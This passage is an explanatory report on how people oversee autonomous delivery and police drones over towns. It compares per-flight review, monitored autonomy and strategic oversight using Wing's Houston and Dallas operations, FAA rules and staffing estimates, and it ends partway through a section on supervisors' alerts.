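# Human oversight of autonomous drones over populated areas

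## Where a person can act in an autonomous drone flight

Autonomous drones are unmanned aircraft that fly a route under software control, with nobody steering. Companies use them to carry meals, groceries and medicines to homes, and police and fire departments send them ahead to emergency calls. A drone, its ground station and the link between them make up an unmanned aircraft system (UAS). Most of these flights go beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning no operator can see the drone with the naked eye, so any control people have over them depends on screens, radio links and decisions made in advance.

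People can oversee autonomous drones by approving and commanding each flight, or by watching many drones at once and stepping in when something looks wrong. They can also set limits beforehand, leave the flights to software and study the results. Regulators, operators and other airspace users disagree about which of these methods is safe enough over a town. The dispute is over how many drones one person can follow, whether a warning leaves time to act, how much danger people on the ground should bear, and who is responsible for an accident.

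### From order to return

Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, plans to serve the Houston area from up to 75 launch sites in the car parks of shops and malls. The details of its flights come from a report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026). Wing prepared the document under the regulator's supervision, so it is a good guide to how the system should work but not to how often it fails.

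Each launch site, or "nest", holds up to 24 drones and serves addresses within about six miles. Each nest is limited to 400 deliveries a day, or one launch every two and a quarter minutes over a 15-hour day. At that rate, 75 nests would make 30,000 deliveries a day. Wing expects to start well below that.

When an order arrives, Wing's software assigns a drone and sets its path to the address and back before takeoff. Wing (2021) listed the inputs as weather, known obstacles, airspace restrictions and regulations. The planner can also route around schools and daycare centres depending on the time of day, and it varies the paths so that they don't all pass over the same street. Boundaries around areas the drone must avoid are called geofences, which are lines in the navigation software that it may not cross. A geofence restricts only a drone that has it in its software, and its reliability depends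 on the accuracy of the map.

The software also compares the new plan with those of other flights so that two drones do not head for the same place at the same time, a process called strategic deconfliction. A company can do this for its own fleet on its own computers, but different companies have to exchange plans. Wing's public safety page, *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, lists UAS traffic management (UTM) as the company's system for sharing the sky with other drone operators. Strategic deconfliction does not protect against an aircraft whose pilot filed no plan.

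A person could approve every route at this stage. With a launch every couple of minutes, though, they would have little information beyond the map the software has already used, unless they knew of something missing from it, such as a street fair that afternoon. People have more to contribute earlier, when they choose which schools go on the list, set the wind limit and decide whether a neighbourhood gets the service.

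Once a day, every drone hovers about six feet up for about a minute while it exercises its systems, and the software will not assign it a delivery until it has done this. The drone goes through more automatic checks before the flight and does not proceed if one of them finds something unexpected. A technician can still ground a drone that has passed. A pilot can also judge that the weather is turning, which probably matters more because a squall is a common-cause event, meaning it affects many drones at once.

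At launch the drone climbs to 23 feet and hovers for 30 seconds while it picks up the package. When a reporter visited a Walmart in Frisco, Texas, for Flying's *How It's Delivered*, store staff carried the orders out and a Wing loader attached each one to the drone's tether, using a tablet to match it to the right aircraft. People were therefore involved in every flight but did not command any of them. The Houston plan reduces even this involvement by including 100 to 300 autoloaders, Y-shaped stands from which a drone hooks a package as it passes overhead.

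Launch is also the last point at which a person can refuse a flight with little consequence. Holding a delivery drone on the ground only makes the delivery late, but after takeoff the drone has to come down somewhere, however the flight is stopped.

The drone cruises at 150 to 300 feet and 59 miles per hour, so even the farthest address is only about six minutes away. During those minutes, a person acts through the command link, the radio or mobile-network connection that sends the drone's position and condition to the ground and carries orders back. The person might tell the drone to return, hover or land. An intervention is a human command that changes a flight in progress or stops further launches.

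The link can drop out behind a building or fail along with a phone network, and the flight still has to end safely. Designers therefore give the drone contingency behaviours, which it carries out by itself when something fails. Wing says its drones can abandon the delivery and fly back to the nest, or make a slow, controlled landing, aiming for places such as trees or fields where people and traffic are less likely. A person can override some of these behaviours while the link works, sometimes by choosing the riskier option. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a rescue system, then in development with firefighters, in which a person may forbid a drone with a low battery from flying home because it is in the middle of a critical task.

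Detect and avoid, one of two automatic functions that run throughout the cruise, combines sensors and software to find other aircraft and keep the drone clear of them. Much of it relies on ADS-B, a signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its position. Aircraft without a transmitter are harder to find, and detecting them takes cameras, microphones or radar. According to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*, Wing uses ADS-B for its first look at the airspace and uses detect and avoid in flight, and the FAA has allowed it to operate without human observers.

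Conformance monitoring, the other function, automatically checks that a drone is keeping to its plan. According to DRONELIFE, a trade news site, its purpose is to alert the operator when a drone behaves abnormally. What happens next depends on whether anyone is there to read the alert. The FAA's *xTM Lexicon* (2022) divides protection against collisions into strategic management, separation and collision avoidance. A person may have hours to think about strategic management but only seconds for collision avoidance.

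At the address, the drone descends vertically to 23 feet above a yard, driveway or car park, hovers for about 30 seconds and lowers the package on a line. Software holds the drone in position and operates the winch. The customer in the garden has the best view of the drop but cannot control the drone. An operator could cancel the drop if a child or dog wandered underneath, provided the drone sends a picture and someone is free to look at it.

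The return leg works like the outbound one, but without the package, and the drone lands on its assigned pad. Once a flight is over, people can only review it. Perhaps nobody opens the log of a routine flight. After a contingency landing, Wing staff go out to collect the drone, and someone should ask whether the hardware or the planning rules need to change.

### Three models of oversight

Operators can assign these chances to act to different people, or to nobody. In per-flight review, a person approves each flight and usually commands it. In monitored autonomy, the drones fly themselves while a person watches several and can intervene. In strategic oversight, people set limits, approve changes and review results, but need not watch individual flights.

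| | Per-flight review | Monitored autonomy | Strategic oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the flight? | A person, one flight at a time | Software, under rules that people set; a supervisor can hold launches | Software, within limits that people approved beforehand |
| Who watches it? | The person who approved it, or a pilot assigned to it | A supervisor with several drones on screen | Software; people see fleet-wide results and serious alerts |
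| Who can change it? | That person, at any point while the link holds | The drone's software, and the supervisor by intervention | The drone's software; people change the limits or suspend the service |
| Who reviews it afterwards? | The pilot, with the company if something went wrong | Company staff, mainly flights with alerts or interventions | Company staff, as their main task, across many flights at once |

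Per-flight review fits most easily with existing US rules, which give a remote pilot in command final authority and responsibility for a flight. In monitored autonomy, the person who watches the fleet is a supervisor, although companies often still call them a pilot. Strategic oversight is closest to the US proposal for routine BVLOS flights, which would move responsibility from individuals to organisations, according to the FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025). The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which has been under government review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

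The choice of model makes less difference in an emergency than it may appear from the table. Under all three models, no one can control a drone that has lost its command link, and the same contingency behaviour brings it down.

Engineers often describe these arrangements by where the human stands relative to a control loop. Roughly, per-flight review puts a person "in the loop", monitored autonomy puts one "on the loop", and strategic oversight puts people "over the loop". The match is loose because the labels have no agreed meaning. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Initial Advanced Air Mobility Operations* (2023) reserves its version of "in the loop" for a human who is always in direct control of the automation, which excludes someone who reviews and approves every delivery but lets the software fly it. The association's human over the loop monitors passively and steps in when the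 automation prompts them, so a person must still be on duty for each flight, which strategic oversight does not require. EU Drone Port, summarising a method from the regulators' group JARUS, adds a human "off the loop", who has no part in monitoring or managing the system. Strategic oversight seems to fall between the association's "over the loop" and this "off the loop", since nobody has to watch the flight but people set its limits and will review the results.

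Which label fits a supervisor also depends on how closely they can watch each drone. A person can actively watch three drones, but with thirty they will mostly wait for alerts, which moves them from "on" the loop to "over" it without any change to the software. The label can also change during a mission. In the rescue system of Agrawal and colleagues, people can raise or lower a drone's permissions during the flight. A drone with few permissions must ask a human to confirm that it has found a victim before it starts tracking, while one with more permissions starts tracking at once.

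The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies tasks instead of aircraft. Automation may assist a pilot with a task, perform it under the pilot's supervision, or perform it unsupervised. In the unsupervised case, the pilot may be able to take over in some conditions or may have no means of doing the task at all. This scheme is clumsier than a single label for the whole aircraft but more useful, because it can describe a delivery in which software handles the route alone and a person makes the decisions about weather.

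### What a populated area changes

A drone that lands immediately over farmland will usually come down in a field, but over a suburb it could hit someone. The chance that a drone injures or kills a person below is called the ground risk. The drone's weight makes a good deal of difference to this risk, and so to how safe it is to land immediately. Wing's smaller Houston drone weighs under 15 pounds with its package, and the larger one weighs under 25. For a delivery operation in Charlotte, North Carolina, the FAA (2025) described a drone that weighs about 92 pounds at takeoff and carries a package of about five pounds.

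There are also fewer places to land. Trees and fields are sensible targets where they exist, but in a dense neighbourhood the options are roofs, roads and back gardens, and the drone may have little battery left to look for somewhere better. A supervisor who orders a landing in a hurry faces the same poor choice, possibly with a worse view than the drone's sensors provide.

A planner that works from known obstacles cannot route around a crane that arrived overnight unless somebody has reported it or the drone can sense it. The FAA records that Wing updates its planning software monthly. Whether newer obstacle data reaches the planner between updates matters more to safety than who presses the launch button. Unexpected obstacles are a reason to keep a person involved, since pilots have traditionally dealt with situations that designers did not foresee, as the FAA notes in its automation framework.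 The FAA also warns that automation can add to a pilot's workload in these demanding situations, and that pilots who seldom do a task by hand get worse at it. A supervisor is therefore a weaker safeguard than a practised pilot with only one aircraft to think about, though how much weaker would have to be measured.

Police, news and air-ambulance helicopters fly low over towns, and those using hospital helipads pass through the heights at which delivery drones cruise. The proposed US rule would make some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to drones. AVweb reports that it makes exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for certain controlled airspace around busy airports, and for areas in the highest of its population-density classes. In those places the drone would have to find and avoid even a helicopter that transmits nothing. VAI's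 *Part 108*, from the trade body Vertical Aviation International, sets out the stricter position of several aviation groups that crewed aircraft should always have right of way. The groups have a point, at least in the suburbs that fall outside the densest class, because a helicopter pilot could hardly be expected to spot a foam drone with a five-foot wingspan in time to yield to it.

According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the proposed rule would also set five categories of flight over people, with tighter limits as population density rises and a ban on flights over large open-air gatherings.

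### How operators mix the models

A drone service can combine several models of oversight in one flight, as Wing does. Its software plans each route, and automatic checks can stop a drone from taking off. Wing says its pilots complete FAA-approved training so that they can make safety decisions about local weather and air traffic. Flying's reporter watched flights in Frisco that were under monitored autonomy, with pilots in another Dallas suburb, about an hour's drive away, following dots on a screen much as air traffic controllers do. The list of schools to avoid, the fixed cruise speed and the monthly software update are part of strategic oversight, because people decide them for thousands of flights at a time.

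The division between people and automation can vary even within one task. Wing's drones give way to police and fire drones that Wing knows are operating nearby, sometimes automatically through UTM and sometimes after people at the two organisations coordinate manually. Automatic exchange is faster but works only with agencies connected to the system. Other agencies need manual coordination, which depends on someone being available to do it.

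The mix of human and automated work is also shifting toward automation. Wing no longer uses observers to watch the sky, and autoloaders will replace the people who load packages at some of its pickups. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) presents this shift as policy, stating that automation in aviation aims to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions".

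## Per-flight review: a person answers for each flight

Per-flight review relies on the individual decisions that the FAA's strategy aims to reduce. A reviewer considers each flight, including who will be underneath it that day, and can refuse to approve it. The case for this review is strongest where the planning software has no data. A reviewer who lives in the town may know that the high school is holding its graduation on the football field that afternoon, or that roofers have started work next door to the delivery address, even if neither fact is in any database. The reviewer can hold a flight because of a doubt, without proving that it is dangerous, because a delay does so little harm. If something goes wrong, the neighbours can question the person who reviewed and approved that flight.

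US rules for small drones also rely on the pilot's judgment. When the FAA wrote them, some commenters wondered whether it had considered maximum wind speeds. The FAA declined to set a limit and left the decision to the pilot, explaining in the Federal Register (2016), the government's official journal, that small drones handle wind so differently that a single limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others. This reasoning is weaker for a delivery fleet, because a company that flies one or two models can test them and set a limit for each. A reviewer's opinion about the wind then adds little unless they know how it gusts on a particular street.

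Local knowledge also depends on where the reviewer works. The 2016 rules required the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, so somebody was always nearby. Wing's pilots for Frisco work about an hour's drive away. A reviewer that far away knows about the graduation only if the company hires people from the town or has someone there to ask.

### A review from airspace to launch

*Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the federal aviation regulation covering drones under 55 pounds, lists what a remote pilot in command must check before each flight but sets no minimum time for the checks. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. For a parcel delivery, a careful reviewer might do the checks in the following order.

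**Airspace and notices.** Flights in controlled airspace around airports need prior authorisation from air traffic control, and temporary notices can close other areas, such as the area around a wildfire. Software does this check better than a person. The boundaries are coordinates and the notices have start and end times, so a program can compare the whole route with all of them and repeat the comparison just before takeoff. A person helps when the situation changes before a notice is published, for instance when a police helicopter starts circling.

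**Weather.** Part 107 requires three miles of visibility from the control station and keeps the drone at least 500 feet below clouds and 2,000 feet to the side of them. Software can check more weather stations than a person can, and more often. A person's judgement still matters when the weather changes faster than the stations report. But a squall affects the whole fleet at once, so one person can decide for every drone, and asking reviewers to decide again for each flight wastes their time.

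**The route.** The pilot must consider people, property and hazards on the ground, so the reviewer checks the route for anything temporary, such as a crane or a street market. The FAA also expected pilots to consider where a failing drone would come down. A drone with rotors tends to drop almost straight down, while a fixed-wing drone glides farther. Software can calculate the fall more accurately than a person, but a person can spot what is missing from the map. Reviewers probably add most when checking the route, provided they have a recent aerial picture, the city's list of event permits or a contact at the store.

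If the drone lowers its package on a line, the reviewer checks the drop point for wires, branches and signs that people use the space. Someone must also check that the package is secure and won't impair the drone's handling. Software can measure the open space in an image and reuse a spot that worked before. Neither software nor a reviewer can tell at launch who will be in the garden six minutes later, so a camera check just before the drop is more useful than a longer review beforehand.

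**Aircraft health.** The pilot must check that the drone is in a safe condition, that its control links work and that it has enough power. Software is better at checking the numbers, since it can compare a battery's voltage with readings from the same battery's last hundred flights. It is less reliable when the sensor is wrong. Audronis and Abramovitz describe such a fault in *A New Air Traffic Control*, from tests of software that lets one pilot control several drones. Wind distorted the altitude readings of a drone they had built because its barometer had no shield. They noticed a similar problem in a commercially made drone, which the manufacturer had apparently not tested in wind. An automatic check in still air could have missed the problem in both drones.

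The team also stopped after every flight to discuss what had happened, and says this helped it adjust to signal interference, conflicting sensor readings and errors in the code. This is good evidence for having engineers closely review a new system between flights, but much weaker evidence for having a reviewer approve the thousandth flight of a mature one.

**The decision to launch.** The remote pilot in command must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. The FAA wrote in 2016 that a flight must not take place if the pilot can't meet the rules on flying over people and avoiding such hazards. Software can refuse a flight that fails any single check, but it is harder to write a rule for one that narrowly passes every check, with a gusty wind, an ageing battery and a busy pavement below. People can weigh these things together, but *Operationalizing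 Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on managing AI systems, warns that different reviewers may apply different ideas of acceptable risk.

Software can also keep checking after launch, whereas a person's approval starts to go out of date as soon as the drone leaves the ground. The program that Audronis and Abramovitz tested sends a drone its waypoints a few at a time and checks the positions of other aircraft before releasing the next one. They report no collisions, even with drones ten feet apart inside a netted enclosure. However, the tests were small, with six drones in the largest one they mention, and the developers were assessing their own product.

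### One pilot, one drone

The rule closest to per-flight review is 14 CFR 107.35, which bars anyone from acting as remote pilot in command, handling the controls, or serving as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive it for a particular operation. Part 107, which contains the rule, does not apply to air carrier operations, so a delivery company with an air carrier certificate may work under other rules and exemptions.

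The FAA has changed the wording once. The original rule barred a person from acting to "operate or act as" a remote pilot in command of several drones (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The FAA realised that readers might take "operate" to cover companies, which would limit a firm with ten pilots to one drone in the air, so it replaced the word with "manipulate flight controls" in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021). A company may now run many flights at once if each drone has its own remote pilot in command. The Air Line Pilots Association welcomed the clarification and strongly supported keeping the limit on individuals. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, did not object but pointed out that waivers were available.

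The FAA offered no new safety argument for the limit in 2021, so its case is still the one it made in 2016. Its main concern was that each additional drone would leave the pilot less attention for the others. A pilot had to watch both the drone and the sky around it to avoid hitting a crewed aircraft. The agency accepted that software might ease this problem by flying several drones as one system, but feared that if one drone lost its link, the pilot might lose control of them all.

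Supporters of the limit included several groups of agricultural pilots and the Teamsters union, which wanted to keep it until there was "technological certainty" that automated package delivery would not endanger workers or the public. Amazon replied that the FAA was wrongly assuming constant manual control, and other companies said the technology for flying several drones safely already existed. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* quotes the FAA as saying that none of the more than 4,500 comments it received included data showing that the technology was safe or mature. It also quotes later FAA guidance that automation does not entitle a person to operate more than one drone.

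Amazon's argument about attention was more convincing than the FAA's, at least for the flights at issue here. The FAA assumed a pilot who scans the sky by eye, which no pilot does for a drone flying beyond visual line of sight with working detect and avoid. The worry about shared failures remains more convincing. In the tests by Audronis and Abramovitz, a broken telemetry link made every drone stop where it was, and a person could then land them one by one. That design is sensible for a few drones hovering over a test site, but over a town it would leave a fleet in the air with its batteries draining.

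The limit stops a pilot from flying two drones at once, but it doesn't ensure that the pilot reviews each flight carefully. A pilot can comply while barely looking at the route and launching each flight as soon as the last one lands. A separate duty to carry out pre-flight checks requires a review, and a company can meet that duty with thorough checks or poor ones.

### The staff needed for 2,000 flights

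The cost of per-flight review depends on how long the person spends on each flight. The table describes a service that makes 2,000 ten-minute flights over a 15-hour day. All its figures are illustrative, including the $30 hourly wage, and they leave out breaks, training and the dinner rush.

| What a person does for each flight | Person-hours a day | Average number on duty | Wages per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
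| Signs it off in 30 seconds | 17 | 1.1 | $0.25 |
| Reviews it for four minutes | 133 | 8.9 | $2.00 |
| Pilots it for all ten minutes | 333 | 22 | $5.00 |
| Reviews it for four minutes, then pilots it | 467 | 31 | $7.00 |

A pilot who follows Part 107 has to do the work in the last row, because the pre-flight checks are required in addition to the flight itself. At Wing's planned maximum of 30,000 deliveries a day in Houston, four-minute reviews alone would take 2,000 person-hours a day.

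Two dollars is a lot to add to the price of delivering a coffee but very little for an urgent medicine, so per-flight review is easiest to afford where flights are few and valuable. A hospital service making 40 flights a day would need less than three hours of review a day at four minutes per flight. Emergency response also involves few flights, but it is a harder case because a drone that waits four minutes for approval may arrive after the first patrol car.

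A 30-second review gives a person about five seconds for each of the six steps above, which is enough time to check little more than a row of green lights. Shortening reviews this much is still an obvious way for a busy delivery company to save on staff, because two people could then sign off on every flight, even with a launch every 27 seconds.

### When sign-off becomes a formality

Critics of per-flight review expect quick approvals to become automatic. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls this ceremonial review and distinguishes it from substantive review, in which the reviewer examines the evidence. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that overloaded reviewers slip from substantive into ceremonial review. It also notes that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly taken place under simulated conditions.

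Drone operators do not seem to publish how often their reviewers refuse a flight, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of work. Some of the most direct evidence is from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked code reviews at one company as automated review took over part of the work. Reviews with a human comment became less common while silent approvals held steady, so silent approvals made up a growing share of the remaining human reviews. This fits the critics' prediction but doesn't prove it, because a silent reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Code that passes review can also still go through tests before anyone relies on it.

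People do not always defer to a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier habits. However, a judge has more independence and time than someone clearing a queue of parcel flights, and the book warns that approving each decision turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high.

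A low refusal rate is not enough to show that a reviewer has stopped checking flight plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is unsafe. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of plans, and one who never looked would approve all of them. At four minutes per review, a reviewer would see 120 plans in an eight-hour shift and an unsafe one about once every eight shifts, so it could take months to tell the two reviewers apart from their records.

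A company can find out sooner by planting faults. It could add to the queue a plan that crosses a closed festival street, block the launch in the software, and see whether the reviewer objects. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test for people who approve the actions of AI systems. It also recommends recording how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. According to the paper, if their approvals are a formality, the system is more autonomous than officially described. A drone company in that position would be claiming per-flight review while software was in effect approving the flights.

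*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by AI, adds conditions that a company could apply before it hires anyone. Reviewers should have more time than a competent person needs for the task, and should record their own judgement before they see the machine's output. A drone reviewer would then mark the hazards on a map before seeing that the planner had cleared the route. These conditions would make it harder to approve flights out of habit, but they would also rule out the 30-second sign-off and bring back most of the staffing bill.

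### Reviewing only the unusual flights

Defenders of human review can answer that most flights don't need it. Under review by exception, software clears routine flights and sends only the unusual ones to a person, who then has time to examine them properly. If the software flagged 5 percent of the 2,000 flights, and reviewers also checked a random 20 of the rest, four-minute reviews would take eight hours a day in total. One person could do them in a shift, although covering the full 15 hours would take two people.

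Everything then depends on the flagging. At a minimum it would have to catch:

- flights that pass several checks by a narrow margin, since each check alone would clear them;
- a first delivery to an address, or a drop point that has changed since the last one;
- temporary hazards and gatherings along the route, including those that people report by phone;
- a drone that has just had a repair or a software update, or whose sensors disagree;
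- missing or out-of-date information, which the software should never treat as a sign that all is well.

Temporary gatherings are the hardest item to flag. If the flagging system draws on the same data as the planner, it will classify a flight over an unrecorded street fair as routine, and a reviewer who knows about the fair will never see the plan. To keep the benefit of local knowledge, a company would have to collect it separately, from event permits, store staff, the police and residents. The random sample can also reveal a kind of hazard that the flags miss, but at 20 flights a day it would probably miss a fair that lasts one afternoon.

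The software can also misapply past approvals. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on human approval in AI workflows, describes how this happens when a system files different situations under the same label. A drone service would make this mistake if it identified a flight only by its address and route. A reviewer might approve a drop into an empty garden on a Tuesday morning, and the software could then apply that approval to a drop on a Saturday afternoon, when there is a birthday party on the lawn. Including the day and hour would prevent this particular error but send more flights to review.

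There is no settled method for drawing these lines. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* favours selective human oversight over checking everything, but lists when to call in a person and which cases to put first as open questions. For the 95 percent of flights that raise no flag, people have approved only the rules for flagging. This is closer to strategic oversight than to per-flight review, and it means the company can no longer tell every resident that somebody looked at the flight over her house.

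The workload would also be uneven. On a stormy afternoon the software might flag half of the flights, and a team sized for 5 percent would have ten times its usual number of flights to review. The safe rule is to keep a flagged flight on the ground until someone has reviewed it, even if the parcel is late. Managers will be tempted to relax that rule, or to hurry the reviewers, on the days when careful review is most useful.

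## Monitored autonomy: one person watches many flights and can intervene

The case for monitored autonomy is that software can handle routine deliveries while a supervisor deals with situations its designers did not prepare it for. Someone who only approves flights beforehand cannot respond to a squall that arrives five minutes later, but a supervisor is still watching and can hold the remaining launches.

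A supervisor also sees the whole fleet. If several drones in a row struggle against the wind over one neighbourhood, the pattern may be visible on a fleet display, while reviewers checking separate flight plans could each miss it. A supervisor can also be reached by phone, so a police commander who needs the sky clear over a siege can quickly explain the problem, even without a data link to the delivery company's software.

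Monitored autonomy needs far fewer staff than per-flight review. The illustrative service of 2,000 flights a day has about 22 drones in the air on average. Two supervisors could cover it if each watched up to 16 drones, and six could if each watched up to four. At $30 an hour, supervision costs $0.45 a flight with two supervisors or $1.35 with six, compared with $7.00 for reviewing and piloting every flight. These averages leave out breaks and the dinner rush, but monitored autonomy would still be much cheaper if they were included.

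Supporters of this model have to show that the drones fly safely without close attention and that a person can do the remaining jobs well. They don't have to show that one person can follow 16 drones closely. Wing's operation around Dallas gives a good idea of what the remaining jobs are.

### A Wing supervisor's desk

A Wing supervisor keeps track of air traffic, the fleet and the weather. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the supervisor's desk in a simulator study that Oregon State University ran with the company. The left monitor showed Wing's display of the drones in flight, with an airport weather report in the corner. An ADS-B map of crewed aircraft filled most of the right monitor, next to a channel for messages. Supervisors normally use live weather tools and talk to the staff at the nests. The researchers replaced the weather tools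 with a text report so that they could change the weather themselves.

The layout was slightly different when Japanese researchers visited Wing in September 2024. According to PwC Consulting's *多数機同時運航 海外調査レポート* (2025), a survey of how other countries fly several drones at once, the supervisors had three screens. One showed the nest, one was for giving commands, and one combined messages, calls and air traffic.

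When a crewed aircraft comes near, the supervisor finds it on the map, compares its track with the drones' positions and judges whether it is likely to get close. Wing's drones also receive ADS-B signals and avoid the aircraft automatically, so the supervisor may only need to watch. By contrast, Adams and colleagues expected supervisors in the simulator to pause operations when a new weather report showed high winds or low cloud.

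Supervisors have essentially two commands, one to pause launches and one to make a drone land immediately. They can apply either command to a whole area, and can also land a single drone, but they do not steer. When a drone makes an emergency landing, it descends the last part at about half a metre per second, and the supervisor automatically receives its coordinates and its position on a street map.

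Having so few commands makes the job easier to learn and mistakes less likely. Pausing an area also takes the same effort whether it contains two drones or twenty. But neither command can take a drone around a crane that is missing from the map. The supervisor can only land the drone on whatever is underneath. The supervisor is there to handle situations the software was not built for, but this usually means recognising that something is wrong and choosing a blunt response.

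Recognising a problem can also be hard, because the supervisor has little information about the ground. PwC Consulting reports that Wing deliberately uses black-and-white cameras too coarse to show whether something is a person. This protects the privacy of people in their gardens, but a supervisor could not use the picture to check for a child under the package.

The rest of the job resembles that of an airline dispatcher, who follows many flights from a desk. According to PwC Consulting's summary of Wing's petition to the FAA, the pilot's remaining tasks include starting and ending automated flying, checking official notices, and watching for outside conditions that the drones cannot detect. The pilot also responds to the authorities' instructions when these do not arrive automatically, and monitors how often drones fly over an area. Ground staff in each service area do the physical work,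 such as repositioning a drone on its charging pad.

Wing has told a NASA working group that a supervisor's workload does not grow with the number of drones, because its supervisors mostly act on areas and its drones deal with irregular events themselves. It would rather measure the job by area than by aircraft. This is a company's claim about its own staff, but it makes sense for weather, since one command can deal with a squall over Frisco however many drones are there. It is less convincing for faults in single drones, because twice as many drones will have roughly twice as many motor failures, and someone has to deal with each emergency landing.

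Other delivery companies have given the supervisor more choices. In late 2023, Zipline's pilots could send seven commands to one drone or to all of them, according to PwC Consulting. These included commands to return home, hold, resume the trip and open the parachute. A hold gives the supervisor time to think, which an immediate landing does not. But the supervisor also has to choose between more options, possibly in a hurry.

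### When the supervisor also directs the mission

A police drone pilot flies to see what is happening on the ground, while a delivery supervisor only needs the drone to arrive. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes officers who monitor emergency calls, decide which ones need a drone, launch it from one of eight fire-station roofs and radio what they see to the patrol cars. In one case, a caller reported an angry man waving a gun in the street. The pilot saw that he was holding a phone, and the officers on their way turned off their sirens.

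A pilot trying to tell a phone from a gun can't also watch 15 other drones. Overload is more dangerous in police work than in delivery because, even if every drone flies perfectly, a distracted pilot could mislead officers about what they are about to face.

A police pilot can still supervise more than one drone if all but one need little attention. Player and Stoltz, who work for the American drone manufacturer Skydio, explain in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* how this works with the company's drones. The pilot has a map of all the drones and a live view of each, and can take manual control of any drone with a click. Fleet commands make all the drones pause, return, or descend when a low-flying aircraft is nearby.

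In most of their police examples, the pilot watches one scene while software flies another drone to or from its dock. A fresh drone can replace one with a low battery, or the pilot can send another drone to a new call while the first flies home. Inspection of power lines and other equipment can be closer to Wing's model, because a pilot can start up to four pre-programmed inspections at once and supervise them. Someone still has to review the pictures later.

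Comparing supervision ratios across different kinds of work is therefore misleading. A police pilot with two drones over two incidents may well be busier than a delivery supervisor with 16. Player and Stoltz say that Skydio's software keeps the workload manageable and turns hands-on flying into "orchestration". They work on the company's regulatory approvals, and their post includes no workload measurements.

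It can also be unclear whether a police department is using monitored autonomy. In Police1's *What is the biggest change coming to police drone operations*, two officers from Elk Grove, California, describe a move from one drone with a pilot and an observer to several autonomous drones answering calls at once. They don't say how many pilots are involved, so each drone could still have its own pilot.

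### A crew that shares its drones

A supervisor working alone has nobody to take over if two drones need help at once or if she falls ill. The alternative is a crew of m people sharing N drones, written m:N. The FAA funded a project, led by the safety-engineering company Anzen Unmanned, to work out how such a crew should operate. Ljungren (2023), in *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS*, describes the design, which the team tested in simulation and then in flight at Griffiss airport in New York State. The drones came from the security company Asylon and were flying security patrols.

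In Anzen's design, a "remote operator" watches up to six drones and is legally the remote pilot in command of each. At Wing, this is the supervisor's job. Anzen's supervisor is a backup who watches the operators and can take over their drones. A safety pilot at the site, if there is one, checks the aircraft before flight and keeps watch outdoors.

*Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)* (Ljungren and McLaughlin, 2024) reports that most of the hazards the team identified were the same as for any BVLOS flight. The main new one was that an operator with divided attention might make a mistake or do nothing. The design therefore includes a backup that can step in if an operator is unwell or has to spend a long time talking to air traffic control.

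According to PwC Consulting, the backup's main screen leaves out video from individual drones, but the backup can bring up what an operator is seeing. This seems right, because the backup mainly needs to know whether the operators are coping. One version of the screen covers six operators. If each operator had six drones, seven people would be looking after 36 drones, a ratio closer to 1:5 than to 1:6. Companies that quote only the number of drones per operator understate their staffing.

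Sharing a backup operator works well when only one operator needs help at a time. If a drone over a school loses a motor, its operator can concentrate on it while the backup takes over the other five drones. Sharing works much less well in a storm, when all six operators may want help at once.

*Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for NASA from a working group of government, military, industry and university specialists, covers how to select, train, organise and schedule m:N crews and manage their fatigue. It divides training into classroom, simulator and flight stages, followed by further training, and separately addresses how crew members work together. The group drew on existing practice in the armed forces and in police and fire departments, so the paper offers expert guidance rather than a test of which training works best.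 Ljungren co-wrote it, so it should not count as independent support for Anzen's design.

Simulator training probably matters more for supervisors than for ordinary pilots, because a supervisor of reliable drones could go months without a serious emergency. Anzen's simulations had seven operators of varying experience, six drones and 26 scenarios. PwC Consulting says the problems included failed command links, blank radar feeds and display screens, approaching lightning, and an operator becoming unable to work.

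Wing's hiring requirements in late 2023 are an example of selection. The company wanted an FAA remote pilot certificate and either at least three years of commercial or public-sector drone experience or university-level training. It also encouraged applications from people who had flown crewed aircraft or recently finished a course for airline dispatchers. Both groups should be used to making weather decisions, but not necessarily to monitoring operations that are almost entirely automated.

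### Alerts, handovers and defaults

A supervisor with many drones depends on alerts, which have to make clear what needs attention first. In Anzen's system, a message appears in a text log and over the video from the affected drone. If the operator has to respond at once, a red border flashes around that drone's part of the screen. Ljungren and McLaughlin add that there are also sounds, which help an operator who is looking at a different monitor.

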